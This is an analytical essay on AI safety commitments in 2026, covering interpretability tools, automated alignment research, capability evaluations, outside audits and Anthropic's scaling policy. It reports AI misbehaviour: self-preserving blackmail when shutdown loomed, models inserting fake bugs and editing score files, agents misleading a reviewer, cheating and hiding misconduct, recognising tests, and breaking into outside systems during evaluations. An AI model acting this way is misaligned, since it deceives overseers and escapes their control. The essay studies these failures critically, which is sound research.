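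The three teams that discovered the hidden objective could inspect the model's internals and its training data, and some of them made good use of sparse autoencoders. The team that failed could only converse with the model. This suggests that access matters a lot, but the successful teams had both the internals and the training data, so the game doesn't isolate interpretability's contribution. Three successes in four attempts are also enough to conclude only that the success rate is at least about 25%, at 95% confidence, and all four teams were looking for the same flaw.

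The model has since become a test case for newer tools. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used it to test the Jacobian lens, a method for reading out words that a model is disposed to say but may never write. The method measures how a small change in the activations h at layer ℓ would alter the activations at the final layer, for the current word and later ones, and averages this effect over a thousand texts:

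J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

To read a particular set of activations, researchers multiply them by J_ℓ, rescale the result, and apply the step the model normally uses to turn its final activations into scores for words, which produces a ranked list of words. The averaging picks out the words that the activations generally make the model more likely to output, rather than those they lead it to output in one text.

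Gurnee and colleagues tested the model that Marks and colleagues had built with a hidden objective. Their method listed "reward" and "bias" among its top 25 words at the start of the model's answers, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" It never listed them for a comparison model without the hidden objective. An older method, the logit lens, found neither word at the start of the misaligned model's answers. Gurnee and colleagues then tested a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. On 40 ordinary programming requests, their method found words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" near the start of its answers, and almost never in the answers of a clean model.

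These results are impressive, but in both cases the researchers already knew what was wrong with the model and counted the words that matched. An inspector who did not know about the hidden objective would have had to notice two suspicious words in a list of mostly ordinary ones, such as "chat" and "assistant". Two planted flaws are also far too few to establish a detection rate.

In the most troubling experiment, an ordinary Claude model, Sonnet 4.5, played an assistant that learns from a company's emails that an executive is having an affair and intends to shut the assistant down. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". In 180 runs, the model never attempted blackmail. Gurnee and colleagues then removed the activations associated with recognising a test. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was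 being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, or 7%.

If the runs were independent, finding no blackmail in 180 attempts would normally suggest that the true rate was below 1.7%. Interpretability therefore exposed a tendency that the behavioural test had missed. The 7% blackmail rate after activations were removed is a less certain guide to how the model would behave in a real company, since removing activations can disturb a model in other ways. In most of the altered runs, the model still refused because it judged blackmail to be wrong.

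Even so, Gurnee and colleagues declined to claim that the lens is sufficient for monitoring a model. It mainly finds concepts that have a one-word name in the model's vocabulary, and it shows little readable content in roughly the first third of the layers. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues note in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the representations the lens reads account for less than 10% of the variation in any layer. According to Anthropic, when researchers blocked these representations, Claude still conversed normally but lost its capacity for more complex reasoning. A deception the model had practised until it became automatic might likewise never show up in the lens.

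### Can interpretability find a deceptive model?

Amodei argues that researchers should look inside models because good behaviour is poor evidence of honesty. A deceptive model would behave well when watched, so questioning it is a little like asking someone whether he is a terrorist. He also pointed to how quickly the research was progressing. A year before his essay, researchers could not trace a model's reasoning or identify millions of its concepts, but by 2025 they could do both.

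In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda argued that current lines of research would not produce highly reliable ways to check the safety of superintelligent systems, "with interpretability or otherwise", though he still thought interpretability worth funding. He had once been more hopeful, but in the podcaster Rob Wiblin's summary, he now believed the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead". The technical barriers looked too great to overcome before competition pushed companies to release AI systems at or above human level.

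Nanda and Amodei disagree less than their titles suggest. Nanda later added a note to his post conceding that the claim he had set out to refute, that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception, was stronger than the one Amodei had made. Amodei's goal for 2027 is to find most problems, while Nanda was writing about high reliability in systems far beyond today's. A tool that finds 80% of the flaws in a 2027 model would meet Amodei's goal on many readings without contradicting Nanda's conclusion. But it would not be reliable enough to clear a model for release if one missed flaw could be catastrophic.

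One reader on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, answered that imperfect tools could still help developers align each generation of models a little better, which might speed up the research. A commenter on the Alignment Forum doubted that evidence from a model's internals would persuade anyone else that the model was deceptive. This is a practical problem for a promise to hold back a model. If a scan shows the word "fraud" but every behavioural test is clean, a company's safety staff have to convince its executives to give up a launch because of a reading that even specialists may dispute.

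Nanda proposes combining several methods instead. If two methods each miss 30% of deceptive models and their misses are unrelated, together they miss only 9%. But if the same models evade both because they are good at hiding their intentions, the two methods together still miss 30%. One of the other methods is to read the reasoning a model writes down as it works, but in September 2026 OpenAI reported that its model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor.

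Nanda's July 2026 assessment of the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic published in the external commentary, is probably the best recent evidence on Amodei's goal. Nanda works for a competitor and reproduced the main findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He called the paper fantastic and wanted to use the lens on Google's models. But he expected it mainly to suggest hypotheses to investigators. He also expected it to miss important things and raise many false alarms, and he would not be surprised if it failed to help in a given investigation. He added that basically no existing interpretability technique did better. With at most fifteen months left, Anthropic has a useful tool for investigators but is still a long way from reliable detection.

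### What weight interpretability carries in 2026

Amodei expected in 2025 that tests like his brain scan would probably be a key part of how Anthropic decided whether to deploy its most capable models. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July gives such tests a smaller role. It plans regular "alignment assessments" of how Claude tends to behave, which will include interpretability. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* set a target of 1 October 2026 for these assessments and said the findings would appear in risk reports or system cards, the documents that companies publish about a model's tests and risks. Anthropic describes its roadmap targets as public goals rather than hard commitments.

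The policy also recommends how any developer should argue that its AI systems won't commit catastrophic sabotage. The argument would probably combine restrictions on what the systems can access, tests showing that they lack the necessary abilities, monitoring, and evidence that they aren't inclined to deceive or sabotage. The recommendation doesn't require interpretability, though it could supply some of the evidence about the systems' inclinations. Anthropic says it can't guarantee that it will always be able to make such an argument, because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

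In practice, interpretability has helped to explain incidents that investigators could already see. Gurnee and colleagues give several examples from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the model failed to find a software bug, so it inserted a fake one and presented it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed course and "fake" just before it added the bug. In another, the model edited a file of scores instead of improving the system that the scores measured, and the lens showed "manipulation". The readings help to rule out an innocent mistake. But a careful reader of the transcripts could have found the misconduct without the lens, so these cases provide little evidence about whether it would catch a flaw that left no trace in behaviour.

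### Automated alignment research

Under OpenAI's Superalignment plan, human researchers would solve only part of the problem. They would build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use vast computing power to multiply its work and align more advanced systems step by step. Three years later, researchers at Anthropic have built a limited automated alignment researcher.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked AI agents to correct ten known failures in small open models, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results, and trained the model for about half an hour on a single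 chip. A separate program then scored the new model, and the agents shared their results.

The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests. With shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0, the ordinary average is 0.53 but the geometric mean is zero, so a method couldn't get a high score by doing well on only two of the three tests. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one test for each failure hidden from the agents.

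For each of the ten failures, the agents' top method beat the original model on the hidden test. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety submitted ideas for seven of the failures, and on average the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results and each winning method was the best of about 150. Cost may matter more in practice, since an agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150.

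In two comparisons on flattery, the full system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap to a perfect score. It did better in a more realistic trial, in which Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After training on this data, that model scored 65% in automated audits, close to the 72% of the version that Anthropic released. The audits covered only the same ten failures, so the result does not mean that an AI system had nearly replaced Anthropic's alignment work.

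The agents also cheated, and a monitor confirmed this in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged model hoping for a luckier score, but eight tried to mislead the program that reviewed their proposals. None of these attempts produced a winning method. The true rate may be higher, since the monitor may have missed some cheating. Chen and colleagues also warn that agents with a stronger drive for high scores might manipulate the tests themselves.

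Their method needs a test for every failure it corrects, so the agents can't fix a flaw that nobody knows about. Automated research could therefore make repairs much faster while leaving developers as dependent as before on finding the flaws, which Amodei wanted interpretability to do.

Alignment research also includes questions that no test can settle. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that even AI agents that aren't trying to sabotage work on such questions could produce compelling results with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A developer that knows its research has failed to find a solution can still hold back its next model, but if everyone believes a wrong solution, the developer will think it has kept its promise and see no reason to wait.

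*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) raises a related objection to OpenAI's 2023 plan, that relying on AI to solve AI safety is questionable unless the people who decide on a release understand the solution well enough to answer for it. The short papers that Anthropic's agents wrote were partly meant to help people reach that understanding. But the agents produced far more methods than people could check by repeating the experiments, and AI models did most of the checking.

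## Promised evaluations by developers and their partners

An if-then commitment requires an evaluation that can show clearly, before the company decides on a release, whether the model has crossed the threshold. Many scores are too high to rule out the danger and too low to establish it. A developer that has only such a score, or that gets a clear result a year late, has to decide without knowing what its commitment requires.

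Models now beat experts on most of the simple biology tests that developers once used to help rule out the danger.

### Results that show neither low nor high risk

Anthropic (2026) gave the weakness of evaluations as one reason for rewriting its scaling policy in February. It had found capability thresholds far more ambiguous than it expected, and it wrote that the science of evaluation could not yet provide "dispositive answers". Its main example was biology, where its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly. Anthropic could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either, a situation it called the "zone of ambiguity".

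One trial in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) left it unclear whether the model had reached the company's threshold. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25%. People who also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. This was below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 times, which corresponds to a score of 70%. But Anthropic gives the 63% a margin of 13 points either way, so the true score could be anywhere from 50% to 76%. That range includes the threshold, even before allowing for uncertainty about the internet-only group.

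The report's other results were mixed. Claude models scored about 0.9 on two sets of virology tasks, above a threshold of 0.8, but every participant in the planning trial made critical errors. Anthropic concluded that its most protected models may meet the threshold for helping people with basic training make known weapons, though it was highly uncertain.

The planning trial was small, with groups of 8 to 10 people, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). Even so, the institute listed no human trial for the other six companies it compared, which included OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Anthropic did not repeat the trial for Opus 4.6, its leading model in February 2026. It saves such trials for weaker models, to decide whether they need only lighter safeguards. This is a sensible way to spend money if the strongest models will get the stronger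 safeguards anyway, but it leaves Anthropic knowing less about how dangerous its strongest models are.

The threshold for helping experts create new weapons is even harder to test. Anthropic conceded in February that it had not worked out in detail which kinds of AI help would matter most. In one trial, specialists with doctorates used Opus 4.6 to write reports on new biological methods. Some experts found some of the reports concerning, but no report concerned every expert. Anthropic judged, with substantial uncertainty, that the model had not reached the threshold.

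It later reached the same judgment about a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.1. In a review, MCNAIR objects that most of that judgment depends on trials that may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing the model's help with chemical weapons. If one qualified expert in four would notice that the model's help was dangerous, three experts chosen at random would all miss it 42% of the time, while ten would all miss it 6% of the time.

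### A laboratory trial of novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices with hands-on laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked without instruction on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The models had no safety filters, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

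The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have had the higher success rate. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut a novice's chances of success by about three quarters or more than doubled them.

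The trial was inconclusive because the work was harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues therefore looked for weaker signs of help. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Together the results suggest that AI in 2025 gave novices modest help, and they make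 a very large effect unlikely, but they don't show whether the help was large enough to matter.

The trial may also understate what AI could do for a determined person. Two fifths of the AI group never showed the models a photograph of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. On the other hand, Hong and colleagues did not make the participants do some of the hardest parts of a real project, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

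The models tested in the trial were old by the time the results came out. The trial began on 26 June 2025 with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 was added in August, about two weeks before the end. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, when Anthropic was already selling Opus 4.6. An organiser of the trial, writing for METR (2026), counted four new frontier models released during it. The work took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, whereas a developer typically has a few days or weeks between finishing a model and its planned release.

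The organiser doesn't think a trial for every model is feasible, and suggests running one every six months to check whether the quick tests can be trusted. Adding another model to a trial is cheap once the participants are in place. But this plan relies on developers being able to tighten the safeguards if a trial finds a problem, and a company cannot take back model weights it has already published.

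Anthropic wrote in February that it had supported "an extensive wet-lab trial" whose results remained ambiguous, and complained that more powerful models appear before such studies finish. It did not name the trial and has not confirmed which one it meant. It may have meant Hong and colleagues' trial, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic belongs to, helped to fund. The forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes a grant for a very similar study of novices, but it mentions "a leading multimodal AI model", whereas Hong and colleagues offered models from three companies.

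### Tests that are too easy to measure the newest models

A different difficulty affects tests of whether AI can do long technical projects on its own, which developers use to judge whether it could take over AI research. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR measures length by how long a skilled person needs. If a task takes a person time t, METR assumes that a model with time horizon h succeeds with probability

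P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the probability of success is one half. The number β describes how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer. METR tests the model on many tasks and finds the values of h and β that best fit the model's successes and failures.

This works well when the model completes most of the short tasks and fails most of the long ones. If it also completes most of the longest tasks, its success rate never drops to half within the test, and h depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. With 31 tasks, a success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. By February, METR reported that models had nearly saturated even the larger set. In March, METR corrected a modelling mistake that had raised recent models' time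 horizons much more than those of earlier models, and warned that results were becoming more sensitive to modelling choices. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats measurements above about 16 hours as unreliable.

The curve itself may also be wrong. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a person needs. For AI, tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take 2 minutes. A rise in the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Anyone who sets a capability threshold in hours, or predicts when a model will reach it, has to allow for this.

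In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different estimates of its time horizon, depending on how cheating was counted. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, for instance by extracting hidden code that gave the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure, as METR usually does, gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, but the interval was 13 to 11,400 hours because METR then had no results for several of the most informative long tasks.

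The largest value is at least 24 times the smallest, a difference of more than four and a half doublings. Time horizons had been doubling about every four months, so the decision about how to count cheating changed the result by roughly 18 months of progress. None of the three values is clearly right, because a model that cheats on a task hasn't shown whether it can do it.

METR considered none of the numbers robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's highest threshold for AI that improves itself, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. This conclusion was probably reasonable, but because the independent test was inconclusive, an outside evaluator relied partly on OpenAI's own figures to judge whether the condition in OpenAI's if-then commitment had been met.

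METR has since made its test harder. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Tasks like this let the test measure more capable models, but a computer can't mark them, so testing a model takes more of the researchers' time.

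Some critics think METR's measure makes models look too capable. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that tasks a computer can score are tidier than real work, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks than METR's trend suggests. If Naam is right, a model could reach a developer's threshold on this measure long before it became dangerous. The measure may therefore be capped too low to show what the newest models can do in tests, and still overstate what they can do in real work.

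### Models that recognise a test

Evaluators also want to know how a model tends to behave, and here a more capable model can make the test less informative. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises a share q of tests and always behaves well in those, and misbehaves at a rate r in the rest. The rate of misbehaviour that evaluators see is then

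observed rate = (1 − q) · r

If q is 0.9 and r is 10%, they see misbehaviour in 1% of their tests, while users would see it in 10% of real situations.

The blackmail experiment by Gurnee and colleagues gives some idea of the size of q. If q is 71%, the share of ordinary runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested, and r is 13 in 180, its rate of blackmail once the researchers had suppressed that recognition, the formula gives a blackmail rate of about 2% in ordinary runs. The researchers saw no blackmail in 180 ordinary runs, which would have only about a 2% chance of happening at that rate. The model may have recognised the test more often than it wrote so, in which case evaluators who search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested will underestimate how often it recognises tests. Alternatively, the suppression may have disturbed the model in other ways.

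METR also saw substantial awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about how the tests worked. The model's bad behaviour included cheating and hiding its misconduct. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such behaviour, since this suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse. METR wrote that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection.

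This reasoning is sound, but it makes a clean result hard for a developer to interpret. Although a bad result is evidence against releasing the model, a clean one might mean only that the model has become better at recognising tests. METR thinks that ruling that out takes deep access to the developer's internal systems, and that testing a finished model before release can't do it.

Anthropic argued in February 2026 that the risk of sabotage was very low. The argument depended on the claim that Opus 4.6 was not good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence about its behaviour. Such a claim gets weaker as models become more capable. The Next Web reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic later raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low.

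### What outside evaluators can do with their time and access

Outside testing is meant to find problems that the company missed or preferred not to see, and sometimes it does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites safety problems that the British and American government institutes found before release and that developers then fixed. But most outside evaluators get only the same access as ordinary users, and they work under confidential contracts that differ from one company to the next. Developers participate voluntarily, so an evaluator that annoys one may lose its access.

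Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a much more thorough process in which outsiders use non-public information to check a company's safety and security claims. They propose four levels and give rough cost estimates.

| Level | Time and access | What it could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months; several versions of a model through an interface, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
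| 2. Moderate | Months at least; partial access to the systems' internals, internal records, interviews with staff | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Several years; full access to models and decisions, continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; checks on hardware, unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

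In January 2026, only Level 1 was in use. Brundage and colleagues thought that Level 2 could be ready by the middle of the year. Level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and Level 4 in late 2027, but only if serious investment began soon. Level 3 would require, among other things, comprehensive interpretability research on the company's models, which is limited by current tools. A developer that promised a Level 3 audit today would therefore be making another promise that depends on missing technology. Several of the authors work for organisations that evaluate AI and might gain from more auditing, but they acknowledge that Level 1 can establish little, because an auditor at that level takes most of what the company says on trust.

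An accurate audit of one system can also give a misleading picture of the company. Developers run many versions of their models, some only for internal use or for particular customers, and they frequently change filters and settings. A favourable finding about the public product may not hold for another version, or for the same version a week later.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol fits the first level fairly well. OpenAI gave METR the finished model, a version without safeguards, the model's raw reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on confidential information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public could rely on.

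An evaluator with little formal power can still be useful if it is willing to disagree. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that the risk from AI that automates research was very low. METR reviewed that part of the report in May, after seeing some non-public material, and did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. Because the review appeared about three months after the report, it could only influence later decisions.

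Money is probably not the main obstacle to better evaluations, since a few million dollars a year is very little to a leading developer. The organiser of the laboratory trial considers the shortage of skilled people a bigger barrier than cost. METR warns that its limited capacity may force it to measure a model's time horizon late or not at all. If every large developer kept a promise to use outside evaluators for every important release, there might not be enough good evaluators.

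Outside contractors can also bring new risks. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations dating back to April. The evaluations involved a contractor, Irregular, and a misconfiguration had let the models reach those organisations. When one company supplies the model and another helps run the test, each can easily assume the other has checked that the test is sealed off. A developer that hires a contractor is still bound by its promise to test safely, and in this case keeping the promise required only careful engineering.

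### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei called for developers to slow down and committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said OpenAI would do the same. This could address several of the problems above, because evaluators already inside a company can start before a model is finished, see how the company uses it, and follow up when something looks odd.

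The best evidence by December of what such evaluators could achieve was METR's investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and published their report on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises the findings. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but the estimates came from informal polls and interviews, and people are often poor judges of their own productivity.

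METR could see three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October. These models were important to the result, and evaluators who test only what a company is about to sell would have missed them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the data on public models alone are compatible with a steady rate of progress apart from one jump. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who concluded from the report that Anthropic had apparently already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy. If Cotra is right, outsiders with deep access can sometimes give the clear answer that an if-then commitment needs, although in this case the answer came after the threshold had been crossed.

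The public could not check most of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, according to METR's summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk and could disclose whether they depended on what Anthropic removed. Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it might help other developers. METR's researchers admitted that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations, and that the public would have to rely on their judgment far more than was ideal.

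These terms were better than the ones METR had in June, when OpenAI could have blocked some of METR's conclusions. But the investigation began on 12 August, a month before the pledge, so it shows what Anthropic was already willing to allow. It also covered a single question over a limited period. A permanent team of evaluators would be a larger commitment, particularly if the company had to hear from them before each release. OpenAI would have to change more than Anthropic, judging by the access it gave METR in June.

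### Uncertain tests and precautionary safeguards

Anthropic added safeguards even though its tests couldn't settle whether its models were dangerous, which is a good reply to complaints that the tests were inconclusive. In May 2025, it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed stronger protection against misuse for biological weapons, so it introduced filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and tightened security for the model's weights. It has since required the same for every model of similar or greater ability. In February 2026, it reported that it knew of no reliable way around the filters that had become public since their launch, though its paid testers had found some methods in private, and fixing these took longer than it had hoped.

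The organiser of the laboratory trial also argues for developing safeguards early. Good filters probably take a team of engineers months to build, and a company that waits for a trial to prove the danger must improvise them or delay its release. Using them early also gives the company time to find their weaknesses and adjust them to block fewer harmless questions.

The Anthropic case also shows that a developer can decide to add safeguards and still leave some traffic unprotected. The Next Web reported that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, so the danger was smaller than if the public had had the same access. But this is the sort of gap that Brundage and colleagues warn about,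 and an audit of the public product alone would not have found it.

Precaution also depends on what the safeguard costs. Let p be the chance that a model has crossed the threshold, L the harm that the safeguard would prevent if it has, and C the cost of the safeguard, in the same units as L. Adding the safeguard is worthwhile if

p · L > C, or p > C/L

As an invented example, if a filter costs 2% of the harm it would prevent, a developer should add it as soon as p exceeds 2%, and even a vague test can justify that. If no adequate safeguard exists, the only precaution is to hold the model back, at a cost of, say, 40% of the harm. The developer then needs evidence that p is above 40%, which a result in the zone of ambiguity may not provide. The company may demand even stronger evidence than the formula suggests, because it would bear the cost of holding the model back, while most of the harm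 would fall on other people.

Anthropic's experience fits this pattern. It could afford its filters and added them without knowing whether it needed to, but it found that this uncertainty left it with only a weak case for other companies and governments to act too.

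## Promised safeguards: Anthropic's scaling policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic added its filters before it knew whether its models were dangerous because its Responsible Scaling Policy required stronger safeguards unless it could show that a model was still well short of a capability threshold. Anthropic issued nine versions of this policy between September 2023 and July 2026. In that time it built one of the safeguards it had promised, narrowed another while its own staff disagreed about what that safeguard required, and withdrew its promise to hold models back until the rest were ready.

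### The promise not to train or deploy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the 2023 original as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless the company had measures in place to keep the risks acceptable. The promise covered training as well as release. If it had covered only release, Anthropic could have built a dangerous model and used it internally while it worked on the safeguards.

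The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 was for the models of the time, and ASL-3 was mainly for models that could help people with modest skills and resources make chemical or biological weapons. Each level had a deployment standard to prevent misuse and a security standard to prevent theft of the model's weights. Anthropic defined these two levels in some detail. It later explained that it had deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it couldn't yet tell what models several generations away would need. It already suspected that one company might never be able to meet the highest levels alone, and it hoped that governments would be ready to help by then, though they had not promised to.

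| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Original policy |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | General standards replace many detailed requirements; less frequent testing |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New thresholds; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Fewer kinds of insider that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Complete rewrite; no more general promise to hold models back |
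| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated AI research; a statement that Anthropic may always choose to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | More say for Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust over outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Revised threshold for automated AI research; fewer staff see complete risk reports |

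### Tests that Anthropic could not run or did not define

The 2023 policy required tests with a sixfold buffer, so that they would give a warning well before a model reached the dangerous scale. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one field had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that it could not predict one with confidence using its techniques. It also admitted that one round of tests was three days late and that some tests had left out basic methods of drawing out a model's best performance. Better organisation could have prevented these two lapses, but it could not have supplied the missing science of prediction. Version 2.0 of the policy dropped the fixed buffer and extended the testing interval from three months to six.

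Anthropic had also promised that by the time it built models at one level, it would have defined the tests for the next, so it would need ASL-4 tests ready by the time it had ASL-3 models. It gave up this promise in March 2025, two months before it first activated ASL-3. It explained that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels, and promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The objection is reasonable, since a model might be very good at biology and still poor at AI research. But dropping the promise removed a protection, because a company that defines a test in advance can't fit it to a model it has already built.

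### The filters against weapons misuse

In October 2024, Anthropic published a plan for the ASL-3 deployment standard, with four layers of defence:

1. Access controls. Anthropic would vet customers who had a good reason to use a model with looser safeguards.
2. Real-time classifiers. These are separate AI models that score each request, and score the answer as the main model generates it, so that they can stop a dangerous answer partway through.
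3. Slower monitoring. A cheap model would scan conversations and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one.
4. Rapid response. When monitoring or a paid outside tester revealed a new jailbreak, Anthropic would retrain the classifiers to catch it.

Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and later judged that they had been feasible at a reasonable cost. They were difficult to build, but Anthropic had a good idea of how to do it. The safeguards included classifiers, which are ordinary machine-learning models, and these had to recognise only a narrow range of subjects. The standard was aimed mainly at attackers with fairly modest resources. If someone got past the classifiers, Anthropic could often fix the weakness without retraining the main model.

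Much of the remaining work was coordination, according to Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR devise this kind of policy in 2023 and joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its policy. (His wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president.) Engineers had to build the classifiers into every product and keep them fast and cheap. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions the classifiers blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and get the companies that host Anthropic's models to run the same protections. Any of these teams might have had more urgent work. Karnofsky believes that the policy made the goal hard to ignore, and that Anthropic's systems would not have become so resistant to jailbreaks without something like it. But he is unsure whether this goal deserved so much of the company's effort.

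No reliable way around the classifiers had become public by February 2026. That month, Anthropic set itself the goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company built an automated system and compared it with bounties run on its biological weapons classifiers from April to September. Anthropic counted the goal as met on 6 October, almost three months early. This is good news for the defence, but it presumably also means a skilled attacker with similar tools could still find weaknesses.

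Anthropic promises to keep its protections at least as strong as the original ones, but not that they will always work as well, because a classifier that stays as good as it was in 2025 will protect the public less as attackers improve. Even so, this is the clearest case of a safeguard that Anthropic promised before it existed and then delivered.

### ASL-3 security and the question of insiders

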